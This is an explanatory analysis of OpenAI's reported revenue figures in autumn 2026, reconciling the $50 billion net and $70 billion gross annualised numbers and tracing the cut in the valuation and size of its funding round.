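On 8 October 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told prospective investors its annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion. Nine days earlier, press reports had put it near $70 billion. A source told Reuters that the September figure was almost $50 billion, according to KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. CNBC also confirmed the figure, according to 鲍's article *相差200亿！OpenAI营收被爆巨大预期差* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

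The $70 billion figure counted sales through partners in full and the $50 billion figure did not; OpenAI had not lost any sales in between. The difference still mattered because OpenAI was seeking $30 billion from investors at the time, and a $1.4 trillion valuation looks much more expensive against $50 billion of revenue than against $70 billion.

### When the higher figure appeared

*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), published on the news site Axios on 29 September, gave the higher figure, citing sources familiar with OpenAI's finances who said that "annual recurring revenue" was nearing $70 billion. Strictly, that term covers only subscriptions and other repeating sales, but most of the coverage uses it interchangeably with annualised revenue. Bloomberg reported the same day that the funding talks valued OpenAI at $1.4 trillion. The Axios article also mentioned Anthropic's annualised revenue of about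 $65 billion in July, but not that OpenAI had adjusted its own figure to make the two comparable.

Wheatley (2026), in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*, writes that the media had widely reported $68 billion two months before the October article, which would mean August. This is almost certainly a mistake. The OpenAI figure circulating in August was $40 billion, which Greg Brockman had shared with staff, according to an Axios report cited in 赵's *二季度收入仅增18%！OpenAI“暴雷”，远低于Anthropic*. The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) also describes the $70 billion as annualised revenue for September, which nobody could have known in August. Anthropic's $65 billion was in the news in mid-August, which may explain the confusion. The $68 billion is probably a more exact version of "almost $70 billion".

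Accounts also differ on who calculated the higher figure. Reuters's source said that OpenAI had given it to investors at a separate event, mainly to allow a direct comparison with Anthropic. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) gives a similar account from Axios's sources, who said that investors wanted a comparable number, so OpenAI's revenue was "grossed up". According to 鲍, the investors did the conversion themselves. They could hardly have done that without OpenAI's data on partner sales, so OpenAI was probably involved either way.

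### How one sale produces two revenue figures

Mills illustrates the accounting with an example from Francine McKenna, an accounting professor who writes the newsletter The Dig. A customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, such as Amazon's AWS. The provider keeps a cut and passes the rest to the AI company. Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its share of certain partner sales.

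Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16% of what it earns through them, according to a Reuters analysis. The table uses that share as an assumed cut under both methods.

| | Gross method | Net method |
|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | $100 | $100 |
| Revenue recorded | $100 | $84 |
| Provider's cut recorded as an expense | $16 | None |
| Left for the AI company | $84 | $84 |

The AI company ends up with the same money under both methods, and both comply with GAAP, the US accounting rules. According to McKenna, the difference depends on how each company sees its role in the sale, including who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product. If the AI company has that control and responsibility, it records the whole sale. If the cloud provider does, the AI company records only what the provider passes on.

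A company can report partner sales gross only if its contracts support that method. If a partner controls the customer relationship in most of OpenAI's partner sales, OpenAI could not report those sales gross the way Anthropic does. The $70 billion would then be useful for comparing what customers spend on the two companies' models, but OpenAI could not report it as revenue in its accounts.

The size of the gap also suggests that OpenAI's arrangements with partners differ from Anthropic's. At a 16% cut, partners would have to sell $125 billion a year of OpenAI's services to keep $20 billion, but OpenAI's gross revenue was only $70 billion. Consumers provide about half of OpenAI's net revenue, or $25 billion a year. If OpenAI sells to them directly, partner sales come to at most $45 billion, and the partners keep at least 44% of that.

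Microsoft probably accounts for most of it, since the company has long sold OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure. Friar said in November that the Azure contract had held OpenAI back from selling through other clouds, and that she expected such sales to become a powerful source of growth in 2027 (Wall Street Journal, relayed in 杨, 2026, *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*). Her remarks suggest that OpenAI's sales through Amazon and Google were still small in September.

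Reuters describes the net figure slightly differently, as leaving out revenue from sales through partners such as AWS and Google Cloud. Read literally, that would exclude OpenAI's own share of those sales, and the $50 billion would understate what it earns. Axios's version is more likely to be right, because accounting rules don't let a company ignore money it has earned.

Most of the extra $20 billion is therefore money that partners keep, so OpenAI can't spend it on compute. Investors could have compared OpenAI with Anthropic using gross revenue for both or net revenue for both, but OpenAI came much closer to Anthropic on the gross basis. Switching from net to gross raised OpenAI's revenue by 40%. Partner sales made up about half of Anthropic's revenue last year, so deducting a 16% cut from them would lower its total by only about 8%.

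### Growth of 77%, 70% and 50%

OpenAI and its executives gave three growth rates for the third quarter:

| Growth | What grew | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 77% | Annualised revenue, from the start of the quarter to its end | Investor presentation, reported by Wheatley |
| 70% | "Business", quarter over quarter | Friar's television interview, reported by Ehsan |
| Nearly 50% | Revenue for the whole quarter, against the previous quarter | Investor figures, reported by The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* |

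The 77% and the 50% can both be right. Annualised revenue at the end of September depends on the latest sales, while quarterly revenue also includes the weaker sales of July. When growth speeds up within a quarter, annualised revenue rises faster than quarterly revenue.

鲍 describes the 77% as year-on-year growth, which can't be right. Wheatley places it within the third quarter, and Axios had already reported in September growth of more than 70% "since the beginning of the third quarter". The yearly increase was much larger. Third-quarter revenue was about 2.6 times that of a year earlier, a rise of 160%, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) puts it at almost three times. Annualised revenue was only $20 billion at the start of 2026, according to Reuters. For 77% to be the yearly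 rate, it would have had to be $28 billion in September 2025 and then fall to $20 billion by the new year.

Friar's 70% is harder to interpret, because she gave no dollar figures with it on 6 November. If she meant quarterly revenue, that growth would have brought it to $11.4 billion. But four days later, according to 杨, she put quarterly revenue at $10 billion, up nearly 50%. The 70% most likely referred to annualised revenue. However, "quarter over quarter" normally describes revenue for whole quarters, so viewers could easily have overestimated quarterly growth by 20 points while OpenAI was still selling shares in the round.

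Her later figures are consistent with one another. She said that enterprise revenue had doubled from the previous quarter, that consumer revenue had grown 20%, and that each now made up half of the total. If consumers brought in about $4.25 billion of the second quarter's $6.7 billion and businesses $2.45 billion, those growth rates would give $5.1 billion from consumers and $4.9 billion from businesses in the third quarter, a total of $10 billion split almost evenly.

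### Checking the $50 billion against the quarter's revenue

If annualised revenue rose 77% to $50 billion over the quarter, it started at about $28 billion. With a steady rise it would have averaged $39 billion, which is $9.8 billion for three months, close to the $10 billion OpenAI reported.

A monthly calculation gives a similar result. OpenAI's investor document reportedly put annualised revenue at about $30 billion for the end of July, which implies revenue of $2.5 billion that month. September's annualised figure of $50 billion implies nearly $4.2 billion. For the quarter to reach $10 billion, August revenue would have to be about $3.3 billion, roughly midway between the two.

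The gross figure fails the same test. A 70% rise to $70 billion implies a starting figure of about $41 billion and quarterly revenue of nearly $14 billion. So $50 billion is the figure that matches OpenAI's accounts.

It is less clear how OpenAI calculated the $40 billion that Brockman gave staff in August. 鲍 contrasts it with the $30 billion in the investor document, as if both described the end of July, in which case the $40 billion was probably gross. But August revenue of $3.3 billion also works out to about $40 billion a year, so Brockman may have been giving an early net figure for that month. The answer affects how generous the first offers in September were, because the $1.2 trillion valuation that investors proposed was 30 times annual revenue if revenue was $40 billion and 40 times if it was $30 billion.

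### What the price multiples show

The $1.4 trillion under discussion was 20 times annualised revenue on the gross figure and 28 times on the net one.

| Valuation | Annualised revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| $852 billion (March) | $24 billion, net | 35.5 |
| $1.4 trillion (September target) | $70 billion, gross | 20 |
| $1.4 trillion (September target) | $50 billion, net | 28 |
| $1.25 trillion (November) | $50 billion, net | 25 |
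| $1.25 trillion (November) | $40 billion, third-quarter revenue times four | 31 |

The annualized $24 billion from March belongs with the net figures. *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* (Wheatley, 2026) reports first-quarter revenue of $5.7 billion, or $1.9 billion a month, which is close to the $2 billion a month that OpenAI announced in March.

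On the same basis, the multiple fell from 35.5 in March to 25 in November, even though revenue was growing faster. Investors were paying less for each dollar of sales, perhaps because they doubted that the growth would last or wanted more compensation for the losses. Comparing March's 35.5 with September's 20 would have made the fall look much steeper, because one uses net revenue and the other gross.

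Multiples are less useful for comparing companies. Suppose the AI company in the $100 example is worth $2,000. Its multiple is 20 if it records $100 of revenue and almost 24 if it records $84, although its business and its cash are the same. Multiples also leave out costs. OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss was larger than its revenue, and a profitable company valued at 25 times revenue would be a very different investment.

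A revenue multiple doesn't determine the right price. At 20 times revenue of $50 billion, OpenAI would be worth $1 trillion, less than investors had offered in mid-September, but nothing in the reports suggests they had agreed to pay 20 times whatever its revenue turned out to be. The $50 billion net figure came from a presentation to prospective investors, so they knew it before the public did, and some may have been treating $1.4 trillion as 28 times revenue all along.

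### The market fall of 8 October

Technology stocks had opened lower that morning, and they fell faster after the Financial Times published its report. The Nasdaq closed down 1.25%, its worst day since mid-August, and the S&P 500 lost 0.5%, according to Wheatley. (鲍 puts the Nasdaq's loss at 1.4%.) Oracle fell 5.5% and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips in its data centres, fell 8%. Among chipmakers, Intel lost 5.3%, AMD and Broadcom about 4% each, and Nvidia 2.9%. Among makers of optical parts for data centres, Coherent lost almost 10% and Applied Optoelectronics 13%.

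There is a good case that the market overreacted. Only the measure of revenue had changed. OpenAI had the same customers, contracts and cash as the day before, and its annualised revenue had grown by more than 70% in the quarter on either measure. Customers were still spending about $70 billion a year on its models, including payments to partners. That gross figure is arguably the better guide for a chipmaker gauging demand for AI.

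鲍 takes the opposite view, arguing that the gap undermined the belief in strong demand that justifies the industry's spending. 鲍 notes that the Financial Times regards the annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic as the most important single measure of AI demand worldwide, so a $20 billion correction was bound to matter. The argument is not very convincing about demand, but it has more force for companies that rely on OpenAI to pay them. OpenAI has to pay Oracle, for instance, out of the revenue it keeps, however much its partners sell.

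The share prices only partly fit that explanation. Oracle fell further than Nvidia, but the makers of optical parts, which sell to the whole industry, fell further than Oracle. Some of the day's losses also came before the report, so the report can't account for all of them.

The dispute also gave investors a reason to check OpenAI's other numbers. OpenAI had presented two revenue figures, calculated differently, at separate investor meetings, and the press repeated the higher one for nine days without explaining the difference. As a private company, OpenAI had no duty to correct the figure publicly, and it declined to comment on the October report. *OpenAI tries to reassure investors with annualized revenue target* (Rao, 2026) describes the company's efforts to calm investors. However, the target was a forecast, and investors' doubts were about revenue OpenAI had already earned.

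## Late October 2026: a lower price and a smaller target

By 22 October, OpenAI had lowered the valuation it was seeking from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, but it still wanted to raise up to $30 billion. By 30 October, it had cut that target to about $20 billion at the same valuation. Investors' objections to the price explain the first cut well but not the second, because by then OpenAI had given the objectors most of what they wanted.

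### The price: 22 October

CNBC first reported, citing people familiar with the deal, that OpenAI was close to raising up to $30 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion before the new money. Bloomberg reported the same day that that valuation was $150 billion less than OpenAI had been asking. According to Dina, the Financial Times reported, citing documents it had seen, that some investors had pushed back on the higher price. Documents are better evidence than the unnamed sources behind most of what the public knows about the round. If they showed the old price as well as the new one, they also count against Friar's later statement that the higher figure never came from OpenAI.

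If OpenAI raised $30 billion and then listed at $1.5 trillion, cutting the valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion would raise a buyer's gain from 5% to 17%. Dan Ives, a technology analyst quoted in *OpenAI cuts valuation by $150bn to $1.25tn after investor pushback* (Young, 2026), listed a 5% yield on ten-year US government bonds among the things that could upset markets. If bonds paid close to that, the 5% gain at the higher valuation would be about the same as the return on a safe investment that buyers could sell on any day.

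The comparison with Anthropic had also become less helpful to OpenAI. Young reports that investors were now discussing a valuation of about $1.5 trillion for Anthropic instead of $2 trillion. This shrank OpenAI's discount to Anthropic from 30% to 7% at a $1.4 trillion valuation, although OpenAI had the lower revenue. The cut to $1.25 trillion widened the discount to 17%.

That Thursday, OpenAI told investors it wanted them to sign by the end of the following week, Friday 30 October. The final size of the round was still undecided, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI拟融资至多300亿美元，投前估值1.25万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of CNBC's report. The $30 billion figure was therefore a maximum, and nobody had yet promised the full amount.

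### The size and the deadline: 30 October

On the day of the deadline, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its target by $10 billion, to about $20 billion. Its sources said that some investors had reduced their commitments as AI stocks sold off, and that the first closing would probably bring in less than $20 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). The commitments were probably informal promises rather than signed contracts, since investors could still reduce them. *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the $20 billion was only a goal and that OpenAI had not publicly confirmed the round.

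The Wall Street Journal reported that evening that OpenAI had raised about $11 billion. OpenAI had told shareholders that it would raise the rest in the coming weeks from wealthy individuals and family offices, which are firms that manage one family's fortune. Both details are in Kommersant's *OpenAI привлекла лишь $11 млрд из целевых $30 млрд* (2026), a Russian summary of the Journal's article. Another Russian summary, Lenta.ru's *Инвесторы разочаровались в OpenAI* (2026), concludes that OpenAI had missed the $20 billion target too, but this was premature because the round was still open.

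OpenAI met its deadline for only $11 billion of the round, which was 37% of the original $30 billion target and 55% of the new one. It isn't certain that investors had signed for all of it by 30 October, because CNBC said the deadline was for signatures and the Financial Times said it was for commitments. About the same amount reached OpenAI a week later, so those who had promised money by the deadline evidently paid it, and few others can have joined in the extra week.

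### The fall in AI shares

The Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, reached a record on 6 October and had fallen 7.8% from that level by the close on 30 October. Only a small part of that fall came on 8 October, the day of the revenue report. The table lists the main market moves alongside the events of the round.

| Date | Technology shares | OpenAI's round |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October | Nasdaq closes at a record | Talks at $1.4 trillion |
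| 8 October | Nasdaq falls 1.25% | Press reports annualised revenue near $50 billion |
| 22 October | US technology stocks lose more than $1 trillion in value | Price cut to $1.25 trillion |
| 29 October | Alphabet, Google's parent company, falls 12% | One day to the deadline |
| 30 October | Nasdaq falls 2.9% | Target cut to about $20 billion, with about $11 billion raised |

On 22 October Meta, the owner of Facebook, said it would have to raise "hundreds of billions of dollars" to keep up its AI investment. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, warned that a "scarcity of capital" was slowing construction of AI infrastructure. Young cites both as causes of that day's fall, which spread to Asia the next morning. Japan's Nikkei index dropped by as much as 2.3%, taking its loss for the week past 4%. A week later Google, Amazon and Intel reported weak results, which the Journal blamed for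 a further sell-off, according to Kommersant. The Nasdaq 100, which covers only the exchange's largest companies, lost 3.5% on 30 October.

The dates suggest that the market influenced the second cut more than the first. OpenAI was already quoting the lower price on 22 October, so investors must have objected before that day's fall. Shares may have been weak earlier in the week, but the heaviest losses came later. The investors who reduced their commitments probably did so between 22 and 30 October, while shares were falling sharply.

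Falling share prices can hurt a private funding round even when nothing has changed at the company. OpenAI's price stayed at $1.25 trillion while listed companies competing for the same investors' money got cheaper. On 30 October, Alphabet shares cost at least 10% less than they had two days earlier, and investors could sell them at any time. The fall also lowers the price that buyers can expect at a listing. If an investor had expected $1.5 trillion and cut that by 7.8% to match the Nasdaq's fall, the expected gain would shrink from 17% to about 8%.

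### What investors said and what commentators added

The best-supported reason for the round's difficulty is that investors objected to the price. The Financial Times had documents, and OpenAI responded by lowering the price. But the new price was only 4% above the $1.2 trillion at which investors had opened talks in September, and they still didn't fill the round.

People with knowledge of the deal said that investors cut their commitments "as" AI stocks sold off, which describes timing as much as cause. A bad market also gives an investor who doubts OpenAI an excuse that won't offend it. The Journal's sources said that several large investors had shown only muted interest, but didn't give the investors' reasons. The Financial Times adds that Anthropic's coming share sale made commitments harder to secure, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *OpenAI融資目標據報削100億美元*.

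Doubts about AI spending come mostly from journalists. The Hong Kong paper's summary of the Financial Times article treats the reduced commitments as a sign of growing unease over the huge sums going into AI. Lenta.ru quotes nearly the same sentence from Bloomberg, but Bloomberg was also summarising the Financial Times, so this is probably one newspaper's judgement. Tangermann (2026), in *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall*, goes further and writes that investors are worried about the industry's debts and see little evidence that it will become profitable, but he doesn't quote any investor saying so.

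He may well be right, given the size of OpenAI's losses. Its revenue also grew only about 18% in the second quarter, while Anthropic's more than doubled to $11.6 billion. But OpenAI was already losing money in March, when investors promised it $122 billion, so losses alone don't explain the change of mood, unless investors had since learned that future losses would be larger than they thought.

The wait for a listing has the weakest support of the four reasons. Lenta.ru's own interpretation is that Altman's decision not to list in 2026 made the market more nervous. A buyer would reasonably want a lower price for shares they can't sell until an unknown date in 2027. But investors already knew about the delay when they approached OpenAI in September, so it can't have put them off in October. It could have made the other problems worse, since someone who can't sell has more to fear from a falling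 market.

### OpenAI's side

OpenAI declined to comment on the price cut. People familiar with the deal told CNBC that the round was an "opportunistic" bridge to a listing and that investors had started the talks. The price gives that account some support, because a company in distress usually has to sell shares for less than it got last time, and OpenAI was asking 47% more per share than in March. It also had plenty of cash.

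It is less clear who was pursuing whom. Wheatley (2026) reports in *OpenAI closing on $30B 'bridge' funding round to tide it over* that investors from the United Arab Emirates made the first approach. But on 5 October Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock*, described OpenAI as asking for $30 billion "at a price it set itself". These accounts are compatible if OpenAI answered the first offers with a higher price and then looked for investors willing to pay it.

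The size of the round is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's account. If investors were so keen in September, it is odd that OpenAI had raised only $11 billion by the deadline, at a price close to their own opening figure. Perhaps the early offers fell far short of $30 billion and OpenAI overestimated demand. Or investors may have wanted to put in more and then changed their minds, as the Financial Times's sources say some did. Both could be true, and the reports don't show how much of the missing $19 billion investors ever offered.

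Huang's remark about scarce capital suggests an explanation for the shortfall that is kinder to OpenAI. When Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all want very large sums in the same few weeks, investors can like all three and still be unable to give each what it asks for. That would make the shortfall an industry-wide problem, but it wouldn't help OpenAI much in practice, since its spending plans depend on the same pool of money. By 10 November, the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI secures $11 billion as valuation falls below target* was describing the result as a sign of cooling enthusiasm for AI companies in general.

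### Why cut the size as well as the price

OpenAI couldn't sell $30 billion of shares at its chosen price, so on 22 October it lowered the price to attract more investors. A week later, it kept the new price but reduced the amount it planned to raise.

OpenAI had little reason to fear dilution, since $30 billion would have bought only 2.9% of the company even at a $1 trillion valuation. The valuation mattered more to its shareholders. SoftBank's stake of about 13% would be worth about $32 billion less on paper at $1 trillion than at $1.25 trillion, which is more than the whole round was meant to raise.

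Everyone in a round normally pays the same price, so a further cut would also have gone to the investors who had already agreed to invest at a $1.25 trillion valuation. OpenAI would have discounted $11 billion of shares that it could sell at the higher price. Giving up $10 billion of new money was cheaper, and the company could try to raise it again at its listing.

For investors who hadn't signed yet, the smaller target was mostly bad news. They could infer that others with access to OpenAI's figures had declined, or had invested less than they had first offered. A cautious investor would wonder whether only the most optimistic buyers were left. A smaller round also meant that OpenAI might have to raise money again sooner, possibly on better terms for investors. The price had already fallen by $150 billion in a month, so there was some reason to hope for another cut.

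The smaller target could also be read more favourably. By selling less instead of dropping the price again, OpenAI showed that it could refuse a lower offer. A target of $20 billion also left only $9 billion to raise, so potential investors had less reason to fear that the round would fail. How convincing this was depended on whether investors believed that OpenAI had chosen the smaller size or been forced into it, and the press had already reported that commitments were shrinking.

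The deadline was supposed to make undecided investors choose, but OpenAI weakened it. Dina, citing the Financial Times, reports that wealthy individuals would be able to buy in later at the same $1.25 trillion valuation. If large investors could expect similar treatment, they lost nothing by waiting. Anthropic was due to list in mid-November, which would give investors who waited a public market price for the company most like OpenAI.

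## 6 November 2026: the first $11 billion, its investors and its terms

By the evening of Friday 6 November, OpenAI had received the money that investors had promised a week earlier. Bloomberg reported this first, citing people familiar with the matter who put the sum at about $11 billion. One of them expected the rest of the round within weeks, for a total of up to $20 billion, according to 杨 (2026), in *消息称 OpenAI 完成 110 亿美元首期新融资，估值 1.25 万亿美元*. Reuters then confirmed the $11 billion with its own source.

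Ehsan reports that OpenAI declined to comment on the funding, but that Sarah Friar confirmed in a television interview that $1.25 trillion was the pre-money valuation. The $11 billion figure still depends on unnamed sources, but it is fairly reliable because it matches what the Wall Street Journal reported on 30 October, before the payment. The exact day of the payment is less certain. Deutscher writes that investors wired the money that Friday, but the other accounts establish only that it had arrived by then.

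Friar also described the valuation as almost 50% above March's. Her comparison is sound because March's $852 billion included the money raised in that round, though Ehsan finds this unclear and so treats the comparison as approximate.

### Who invested

Bloomberg's sources said that Coatue, a US investment firm, and T. Rowe Price, a large US fund manager, invested in the first closing. They named SoftBank and three venture capital firms, Sequoia, Founders Fund and Andreessen Horowitz, as other investors in the round, without making clear whether those four had paid yet. Bloomberg had earlier reported that a group from the United Arab Emirates was also taking part. The two investors who spoke to Reuters said that SoftBank and MGX "participated in the funding", which probably refers to the $11 billion.

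Deutscher wrote that evening that Bloomberg's sources had not named the backers. Thirteen minutes later, 杨 listed them in a summary of Bloomberg's article. Bloomberg had probably just added the names.

Only rough amounts are public. On 6 November, before the news of the closing, 钛媒体's *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方，软银和Coatue拟各投资数亿美元* reported that the UAE group would be the largest investor, committing billions of dollars, and that SoftBank and Coatue were each discussing investments of hundreds of millions. The Hong Kong Economic Journal's *阿聯酋成為OpenAI新一輪集資計劃最大投資者* gives the same amounts in nearly the same words, so both probably summarise one original report, which neither identifies.

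The table starts with the investors whose participation is most certain.

| Investor | Who named it | Part in the round | Amount | Earlier stake or purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Reuters and Bloomberg | Very likely in the first closing | Hundreds of millions, still in talks that day | About 13% of OpenAI |
| Coatue | Bloomberg | In the first closing | Hundreds of millions, still in talks that day | Existing investor, stake not public |
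| T. Rowe Price | Bloomberg | In the first closing | Not public | Bought employees' shares in October 2025 |
| MGX | Reuters | Very likely in the first closing | Part of the UAE group's billions | Bought in 2024, 2025 and March 2026 |
| Other UAE funds | Bloomberg | In the round, names not public | Part of the UAE group's billions | Not public |
| a16z | Bloomberg | In the round, perhaps not yet paid | Not public | Bought in March 2026 |
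| Sequoia, Founders Fund | Bloomberg | In the round, perhaps not yet paid | Not public | Named in press reports as buyers in a 2023 share sale, size of stakes not public |
| Microsoft | Deutscher | Only a suggestion | None reported | Roughly 27% in October 2025 |

Deutscher listed Microsoft as a possible participant because it had joined at least four earlier rounds. This is a guess, and no source close to the deal has supported it.

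In early October, BlackRock, Thrive Capital and the University of California's endowment were also discussing an investment, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI洽谈阿联酋资本参与300亿美元融资 多家基金或组建财团注资最高100亿美元* (2026). None of them appears in the accounts of the closing. They may have declined, or they may have invested and been left out of the published lists, which were incomplete.

The UAE group's share looks large but smaller than OpenAI had hoped. 金融界 reported that several funds might form a consortium and invest up to $10 billion, and that BlackRock might invest alongside them. If the group had paid that much by 6 November, Coatue, SoftBank, T. Rowe Price and all the other investors would have contributed only $1 billion between them. That is possible, since "hundreds of millions" can mean $200 million, but the group probably either invested less or will pay part of it later.

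SoftBank's investment of hundreds of millions of dollars is small compared with the $30 billion it put into the March round. It would have had to buy about $1.4 billion of the $11 billion in new shares to keep its stake at about 13%, so the smaller investment reduces its percentage slightly. SoftBank had just borrowed heavily to pay for its March shares, and may have been short of cash rather than less confident in OpenAI.

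Most of the named investors had invested in OpenAI before. Capital Brief, an Australian business publication, lists SoftBank, MGX and Microsoft among the backers of the 2024 round, when OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a $157 billion valuation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valuation Reaches $500 Billion, Topping Musk's SpaceX* (2025) reported that SoftBank, MGX and T. Rowe Price were among the buyers a year later, when current and former employees sold shares, also for about $6.6 billion. That money went to the employees rather than to OpenAI. MGX has now bought at valuations of $157 billion, $500 billion, $730 billion and $1.25 trillion.

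Existing investors have seen more of OpenAI's accounts than outsiders have, and they still paid 47% more per share than in March. But the higher price also raises the paper value of the shares they already owned, and the reports don't clearly identify a large new investor who had no such gain to make.

### Who led the round

It is unclear who the lead investor was, or whether there was one in the usual sense. On 22 October, CNBC's sources said UAE investors were leading the round with Coatue. Wheatley, summarising the same report, wrote that the UAE investors were leading and Coatue was only joining. According to Dina, Bloomberg reported that day that Coatue was in talks to co-lead. After the first closing, Ehsan wrote that the lead investors had not been disclosed.

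EconoTimes' *OpenAI Has $11 Billion Secured as First Close Is Expected to Miss* (2026) instead uses the word "anchor" for the UAE investors' expected role in the round. An anchor investor promises a large sum early, which reassures others, but need not negotiate the terms. This term may describe the UAE group better. If Coatue invested less than $1 billion, it supplied under a tenth of the first closing, so any leading role it had came from negotiating or examining the accounts rather than from the size of its investment.

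OpenAI had also taken over part of a lead investor's job by setting the price itself. In early October it had no lead investor but was already offering shares at a fixed pre-money valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to 金融界. Investors normally propose terms and bargain over them, but here they could only accept or refuse OpenAI's price. Enough of them objected that the price came down. It is unclear whether one firm negotiated the $1.25 trillion or OpenAI chose a second fixed price that it thought investors would accept.

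### Terms known and unknown

Three terms are reasonably clear. The pre-money valuation is $1.25 trillion. The round has two parts, $11 billion in the first and up to $9 billion in the second. The Financial Times reported in October that wealthy individuals who invested later would pay the same price as the first investors.

The rest of the contract is private, and some of the missing terms could change what $1.25 trillion means.

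First, if the new investors got preferred shares, the headline valuation overstates what the ordinary shares are worth. OpenAI has said that all its holders own the same type of stock, which is evidence against preferred shares, but it was describing the company after the 2025 restructuring, and a later round could have different terms.

Protection against a lower price later would matter more. Some late investors in private companies negotiate a ratchet, a clause that gives them extra shares if the company lists below the price they paid. If OpenAI listed at a share price 20% below November's, the $11 billion of shares would be worth $8.8 billion, and a full ratchet would give their owners another $2.2 billion of shares, about 0.2% of the company. A ratchet on a round this small would cost OpenAI very little and make the high price much easier for investors to accept, so a valuation agreed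 with a ratchet is weak evidence of what they think the company is worth. No report says that OpenAI offered one, but investors had objected to the price weeks earlier, and a ratchet is a common way to settle such objections without lowering the headline valuation further.

Terms tied to the IPO could make $1.25 trillion an overestimate or an underestimate of what the shares are worth. If investors expect the shares to jump on the first day of trading, they might accept a high price now in return for a guaranteed chance to buy more at the listing price. In that case $1.25 trillion overstates what the existing shares alone are worth. If the terms include a long lock-up, a period after the listing in which holders may not sell, buyers would have demanded a discount, and the same shares without the restriction would be worth more.

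OpenAI has not disclosed how it will use the money either. Deutscher expects the money to help cover infrastructure costs until the listing, a sensible inference given how much OpenAI has contracted to spend. If OpenAI used some of it to buy shares from employees, that part would leave the company, and the post-money valuation would overstate what OpenAI was worth afterwards. If OpenAI had promised to spend some of it with one of the investors, the price might partly reflect the profit that investor expected to make as a supplier.

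### The talks on compute from the UAE

While raising money from UAE investors, OpenAI was also negotiating a commercial agreement to secure more computing capacity from the UAE, according to one person who spoke to CNBC, cited in *OpenAI拟融资至多300亿美元，投前估值1.25万亿美元*. The report gives no amount of capacity, price or date, and does not establish whether the investment depended on the agreement.

Suppose a UAE investor buys $5 billion of shares at a $1.25 trillion valuation, and its owners also expect to make $500 million of profit on a compute contract that comes with the deal. The shares have in effect cost them $4.5 billion, equivalent to a valuation of $1.125 trillion. An investor who agreed with them on what OpenAI was worth but had no contract would have no reason to pay more than that lower price.

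There are innocent reasons to negotiate the investment and the compute terms together. OpenAI needs far more compute than it has, and the UAE has energy and money to invest in data centres. A supplier that also owns shares has some interest in its customer's financial health. But the UAE group is probably the largest investor in the round, so the compute terms could affect how to interpret the price more than they would with a minor investor.

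Four days before the closing was reported, Sam Altman signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi. Their uses range from government permits to the investments of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, according to *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Adnoc signs agreement with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI* (Gnana, 2026) reports that the state oil company Adnoc also agreed to deploy OpenAI's technology with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company. Mubadala and G42 are founding partners of MGX, so some of the same institutions were becoming both customers and shareholders of OpenAI that week.

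These agreements concern Abu Dhabi's use of OpenAI's AI, whereas OpenAI would be the customer in the compute deal CNBC reported. The agreements raise a milder version of the same problem, because sales to an investor add to the revenue that other investors use to judge the price. Adnoc may well find the technology useful, but its purchase is less convincing evidence of demand than a purchase by an oil company whose government has no stake in OpenAI would be.

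The Hong Kong Economic Journal links the visit directly to the investment. It describes a plan to transform the energy industry that draws the oil-rich UAE into spending heavily on AI, in the hope that OpenAI's technology will improve energy production. It dates Altman's appearance at an energy conference to a Friday, but Monday 2 November is almost certainly right, because Gnana's report places his meeting with Abu Dhabi's crown prince on that day and Stanciuc's article on the four agreements appeared then too. Investors had already committed the $11 billion by then, so the signing can't have persuaded the UAE group to join, although the two sides may have discussed the agreements and the investment together beforehand.

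Neither Reuters nor 杨's summary of Bloomberg mentions the compute agreement in its account of the closing.

### Selling shares to individuals

Bloomberg's sources said OpenAI was also working with investment banks to raise money from wealthy individuals and retail investors. The Journal's report a week earlier had mentioned only wealthy individuals and family offices. "Retail" normally means the general public, but US law largely limits private share sales to people with high incomes or at least $1 million in assets besides their home. So the banks were probably approaching well-off clients, or selling through funds that many smaller investors can buy.

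Individuals invested more than $3 billion in the March round through their banks. If they invested $3 billion again, the November round would reach $14 billion. Reaching $20 billion would take $9 billion from them, about three times as much as in March, at a share price 47% higher. They would then supply 45% of the round, compared with about 2.5% in March. EconoTimes wrote only that an offer to individuals might bring the total closer to $20 billion.

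Raising money from individuals has some advantages for OpenAI. Each invests too little to bargain over the price, and many like the chance to own part of a famous company before it lists. The banks also have a reason to help, because they earn fees on the sale and will hope for a role in the IPO.

Individuals buying through a bank are in a weaker position than the institutions. In 2024, investors had to commit at least $250 million before OpenAI would let them see its financial documents, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Capital Brief. It isn't known whether OpenAI applied the same rule in 2026, but a bank client investing a few hundred thousand dollars is unlikely to get the access that Coatue did. Such a client would have to rely on the bank's summary and on the fact that professional investors had paid the same price. That price is less reassuring if the professionals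 also received protections or business deals that individuals don't get.

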